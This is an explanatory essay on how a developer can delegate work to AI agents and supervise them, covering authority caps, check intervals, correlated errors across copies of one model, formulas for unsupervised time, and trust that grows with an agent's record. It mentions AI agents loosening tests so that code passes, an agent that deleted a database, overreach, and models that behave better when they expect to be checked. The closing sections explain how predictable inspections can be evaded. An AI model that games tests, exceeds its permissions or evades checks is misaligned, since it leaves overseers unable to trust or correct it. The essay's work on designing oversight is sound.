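Ball and Gao explain that the cap should equal the order the principal would give if she knew only that the cap was holding the agent back. With *b* = 0.2, this happens when the right share is between 0.6 and 1, so the cap should be the average of that range, 0.8. At *b* = 0.5, the cap holds the agent back in every situation, so it amounts to a fixed order and discretion has no value.

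A cap adds little when the agent's bias is very small, because full discretion works almost as well. It helps most for the middle values of bias in the table. At *b* = 0.3, full discretion is worse than a fixed order, but capped discretion is about a third better than either.

### When a simple cap is the wrong rule

The answer changes if only a few situations are possible. Suppose none, half or all of the program needs rewriting, and the developer permits only those three choices. When no rewriting is needed, the agent would like to rewrite 0.2 of the program, but 0 is closer to that than 0.5 is, so it leaves the program alone. By Anesi and Seidmann's result, the developer loses nothing as long as *b* is at most 0.25. But if the right share could be any value, she would lose about 0.061 with the same three choices, twice as much as with the cap. She should therefore restrict the agent to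 a few choices only when the right share has only a few possible values.

She may also have no idea how common each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss in whichever situation is worst for that rule. Without randomising, she can do no better than full discretion when *b* is at most 0.5 and a fixed order when *b* is higher. She can do better by choosing the limits at random. For *b* = 0.5, the best random rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. For *b* = 0.2, the paper's formula gives a cut only from 0.040 to 0.039, so randomising is hardly worth the trouble when the agent's goals are close to hers.

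The principal also doesn't need to know the bias exactly. He and colleagues show that their rule is still the best one in the worst case if she knows only the maximum possible bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who considers average outcomes instead of the worst case. She should set one cap for all agents if large errors hurt her enough.

All this assumes that the agent's preference depends on the situation. An agent that has learned in training to make tests pass by any means may want to loosen them whether or not the code works. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that the principal gains nothing by giving such an agent a permitted range, because she can't learn anything about the situation from its choice. The paper instead examines rules under which she accepts or rejects a proposal, much as Holloran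 does with his agent's changes.

### How often to check

Suppose each check takes *K* dollars' worth of the developer's time. Drift costs very little at first, but its hourly cost rises by *d* dollars every hour until she checks and corrects it. With *d* = 4, drift costs $4 an hour after one hour and $20 an hour after five.

Over an interval of *T* hours, the losses add up to *dT*²/2, the area of a triangle with base *T* and height *dT*. Dividing the cost of one check and one interval's drift by *T* gives

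cost per hour = *K*/*T* + *dT*/2

A longer interval makes checking cheaper and drift more expensive. Setting the derivative, −*K*/*T*² + *d*/2, to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*K*/*d*)

With *K* = 50 and *d* = 4, this is √25, or five hours. She then spends $10 an hour on checking and loses $10 an hour to drift.

The exact interval matters little. Waiting eight hours between checks costs $22.25 an hour, compared with $20 at the best interval, and checking twice or half as often as she should costs $25 an hour. Most people would also want more than $50 to get out of bed at 3 a.m. If she would want $128, eight hours is the best interval.

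The agent's speed matters more. If it worked 2.5 times as fast, it would drift 2.5 times as far and take 2.5 times as many actions in an hour. *d* would be 6.25 times as high, and the best interval would drop from five hours to two.

The quality of the check matters even more. The formula assumes that each check finds all the drift. If each check has a 50% chance of finding it, and missed drift keeps growing, she should check about every 2.9 hours. Even then, she would pay about $34.60 an hour, 73% more than with perfect checks. A 50% chance may be optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

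She can also let each check decide when the next one happens, as engineers do with some machines. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) uses the rule

next interval = longest interval × *k*^(number of problems) × (1 − worst problem/limit)

with a minimum interval to allow for preparation. Suppose the longest interval is eight hours and *k* is 0.8. She finds two problems, and the worse one is halfway to the limit she can tolerate. She should look again after 8 × 0.64 × 0.5 hours, or about two and a half. This is sensible when she can see the damage, but a careless check that finds nothing would send her away for the full eight hours.

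### Why averages mislead

The interval formula minimises the average loss, which can hide the risk of a disaster. Two agents could each cost the shop an average of $510 a night. One makes 51 mistakes a night that cost $10 each. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance each night of doing $510,000 of damage, and otherwise works perfectly. The shop can absorb the $10 mistakes, but the second agent has about a two in three chance of causing its disaster within three years, which could put the shop out of business.

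Rare errors also become likely over a long run. Suppose the agent makes one serious error per 10,000 actions, and each error is independent of the others. Over the 5,100 actions it could take before a correction, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,100 ≈ 0.40

The risk would fall to 1% a night if the agent made only one serious error in about 500,000 actions. By the same arithmetic as for the Mars drives, the developer would need 299 nights without a serious error to be 95% confident that the risk was that low, and by then she would probably be using a newer model.

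More frequent checks may not help either. A check every five hours limits slow drift, but PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

### Copies of one model

The 40% figure assumes independent errors, but an agent's errors tend to have common causes, such as a misread instruction or a wrong belief about how the shop's server works. Zhang and colleagues found that the overreach they measured was concentrated in particular tasks, which suggests the same. If errors came in batches of ten, with the same average number of errors per night, the chance of trouble on a given night would fall from 40% to about 5%, but a night with trouble would have ten serious errors instead of one or two.

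Running several copies of one model makes this worse, because they share the same training and often the same instructions. If four unrelated agents each had a 1% chance each night of mistaking the live database for a test copy, all four would do so on the same night once in 100 million nights, while four copies of one model might do so on nearly one night in 100. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that delegating to too narrow a range of agents makes failures more correlated and can let them cascade.

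A copy also makes a poor reviewer of its own model's work. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the errors it wouldn't make itself and none of those it would. If it would make half of the agent's errors itself, 55% of the agent's errors get past the review, rather than the 10% the developer might expect. A different model, or an ordinary program that looks for one specific fault, would share fewer of the agent's mistakes.

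For these reasons, the developer should limit irreversible actions separately instead of relying on a low average. If software lets the agent send at most 20 messages to customers a night, she knows that at most 20 can be wrong, whatever the error rate. The limit for deleting the live database should be zero. Each limit should cover all copies of the agent combined, since four copies with a $100 spending limit each can spend $400 on the same mistake.

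### A formula for time without supervision

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for how long a group of AI programs can work before their quality falls below what the principal requires:

unsupervised time = (quality ceiling − required quality − cost of complexity) / drift rate

Quality is the share of outputs that are correct. The ceiling is the highest quality that the programs and their reviewers can sustain. Azevedo measures complexity in bits and multiplies the number of bits by the quality lost per bit. An unpredictable choice between two equally likely routes is one bit. The drift rate is how much quality falls per unit of time.

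The worked example is a partly reconstructed software project in which one program writes code, another reviews it, and three more test it before it is merged. The ceiling is 0.86 and the required quality is 0.75. The workflow has 2.3 bits of complexity, and each bit takes 0.02 off the ceiling, for a total of 0.046. Subtracting that and the required quality from the ceiling leaves a margin of 0.064. At a drift rate of 0.012 per unit of time, the programs can run for about 5.3 units before they use up the margin.

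This margin is a small difference between much larger numbers, so a small error in any of them changes the answer a lot. If the ceiling were 0.83, the programs could run for 2.8 units instead of 5.3. If it were 0.80, they could run for only a third of a unit.

The answer is also an average time. In the random process Azevedo uses, more than half of the runs would fall below the required quality before then, so a developer who waited that long to check would usually be late.

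Azevedo tested the formula only on simulations built from the same assumptions. Doubling the drift rate halved the unsupervised time, as expected, but the formula overestimated the actual times by about 20%. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what shortens a safe run, but a poor way to decide exactly when to check.

His advice about measurement is more useful. In the software project, 62% of the reviewer's outputs were correct before correction and 90% afterwards. If the shop's developer fixes her agent's mistakes each morning and then counts how much of the finished code works, she is partly measuring her own corrections. She should base the agent's authority on how much of its work is correct before she fixes it.

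The same figures determine how much she has to review:

share to review = (required quality − uncorrected quality) / ((1 − uncorrected quality) × share of errors caught)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and its overseer catches 65% of the errors in the work she reviews, she has to review about 85% of the work for 80% of it to be right. Even if she reviewed everything, only about 84% would be right, so to reach 90% she needs a better agent or a better way of finding errors.

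One of Azevedo's simulations also shows that an average can understate the harm from a shared source of error. Two programs relied on the same earlier program and passed their work to a fourth. The links between their errors lowered average quality by less than 1%, but when the shared program failed, the quality of the final output fell by 29%.

### When one person answers many agents

A developer with several agents also has to ration her answers to their questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't need it, or submit a question to a person who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

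Suppose an agent has submitted its question and has no other work left. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as

chance the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / chance the person is available) > cost of a search

In one example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The penalty is 0.1 for each search and 1 for each answer from the person or period of delay. The agent should stop searching and ask the person after five failed searches if she is available half the time, or after seven if she is available only one period in eight.

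An agent with other work should often ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In another example, adding one unit of work raises the chance that the agent needs a human answer from 50% to 75%, even though asking early is the more efficient choice. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the developer's time.

She should consider all the waiting questions when choosing which to answer first. Suppose one task is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while a less urgent task's agent probably won't. If only these two are waiting, she should answer the urgent task's question first. If a third agent also needs a fact that isn't in any record, she should answer the less urgent question first and let the urgent task's agent search, since that agent will probably find its answer without her, leaving her free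 to answer the third.

Wang and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules for when to ask. In tests with real language models on procurement tasks, the method helped most when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, saving 11% on average compared with a method that ignored the queue. But these results covered only ten sets of tasks and varied widely.

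In their model, every answer an agent finds is correct, and no agent acts on a guess the way PocketOS's agent apparently did. Anyone using this method for the shop would also have to stop the agents from guessing, because an agent that guesses never joins the queue.

### Which numbers the developer can measure

| Number | How she could estimate it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's bias | Compare its choices with her own on the same jobs | Her own choices may be wrong |
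| Cost of a check | Time herself | A check at 3 a.m. costs more than one at noon |
| Drift rate | Compare quality in successive periods | The rate may jump after an update |
| Uncorrected quality | Score a random sample before fixing anything | Corrected work may get into the sample |
| Share of errors she catches | Plant known faults and count how many she finds | Real faults may be harder to spot |
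| Chance of a ruinous error | Count nights without one | She would need hundreds of nights |

Azevedo acknowledges that only one of his main quantities, the quality of corrected work, is usually easy to observe, and he warns against using it to decide how much to trust an agent. He estimates the drift rate by fitting a line to recent results, which fails if conditions change suddenly.

A rough estimate of the drift rate is good enough for the developer, because the best check interval depends on the square root of that rate. If the true rate is four times her estimate, she should check twice as often as she planned. A rough estimate isn't good enough for the rate of ruinous errors, and the caps on irreversible actions exist because she can't estimate that rate well.

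### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose changing an agent's authority as its record grows. A new agent would have low limits on the value of its transactions and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little interference. An agent could have standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it would get access only for the length of the task and would sometimes need human approval. If an agent's reputation dropped suddenly or a monitor detected something suspicious, software would cancel its access immediately.

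When an agent fails at a task, the system can give the task to another agent if it is reversible, but has to stop the work or call a person if it is irreversible and important.

They give no formula for how quickly the limits should rise, but a rough one is easy to make. After *n* nights without a serious error, the developer can be about 95% confident that the nightly chance of one is below 3/*n*. If she will accept an expected loss of $10 a night, the agent may risk up to 10*n*/3 dollars a night, which is $100 after 30 nights and $1,000 after 300. She should restart the count when the model changes.

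An agent could earn this trust on easy jobs and then fail a hard one. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents might improve their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and suggest separate credentials for separate skills. The shop's agent might repair tests well for 300 nights, but that would be very little evidence of how it would handle refunds.

### If the agent expects a check

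Every estimate so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it will be checked. Azevedo lists this among his assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models recognized that they were being evaluated, and others in which models changed their behavior accordingly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent oversteps in 0.1% of the actions it expects the developer to check and in 2% of the rest. If she checks a tenth of its actions at times it can predict, she will measure a rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 1.81%, about eighteen times as high. If her estimate of drift were too low by the same factor, her best check interval would be about 1.2 hours instead of five, yet her check results would still appear to support the five-hour interval.

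Checking more often on a fixed schedule can increase evasion. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment in which inspectors visited markets to stop illegal sales of hake, a fish. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other schedule, because they had the most chances to learn when inspectors would come.

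Random checks are the usual remedy. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the person under inspection counts her visits. If she can commit to a suitably random schedule, he obeys the law while she has inspections left. After she uses the last one, he can break the law without being caught. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing each night's checks independently, so that the agent never knows that no checks remain.

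Random checks give the developer an unbiased measurement of an AI agent's behavior, even if the fear of being caught doesn't deter it, as long as the agent can't tell which actions she will examine. A complete log makes this easy because she can choose which hours to read after the night is over. But she can't always hide that a situation is a test, so an agent that behaves well in a copy of the shop may not behave well in the real one. The 20-message cap works whether or not the agent behaves well, as long as the agent can't change it.
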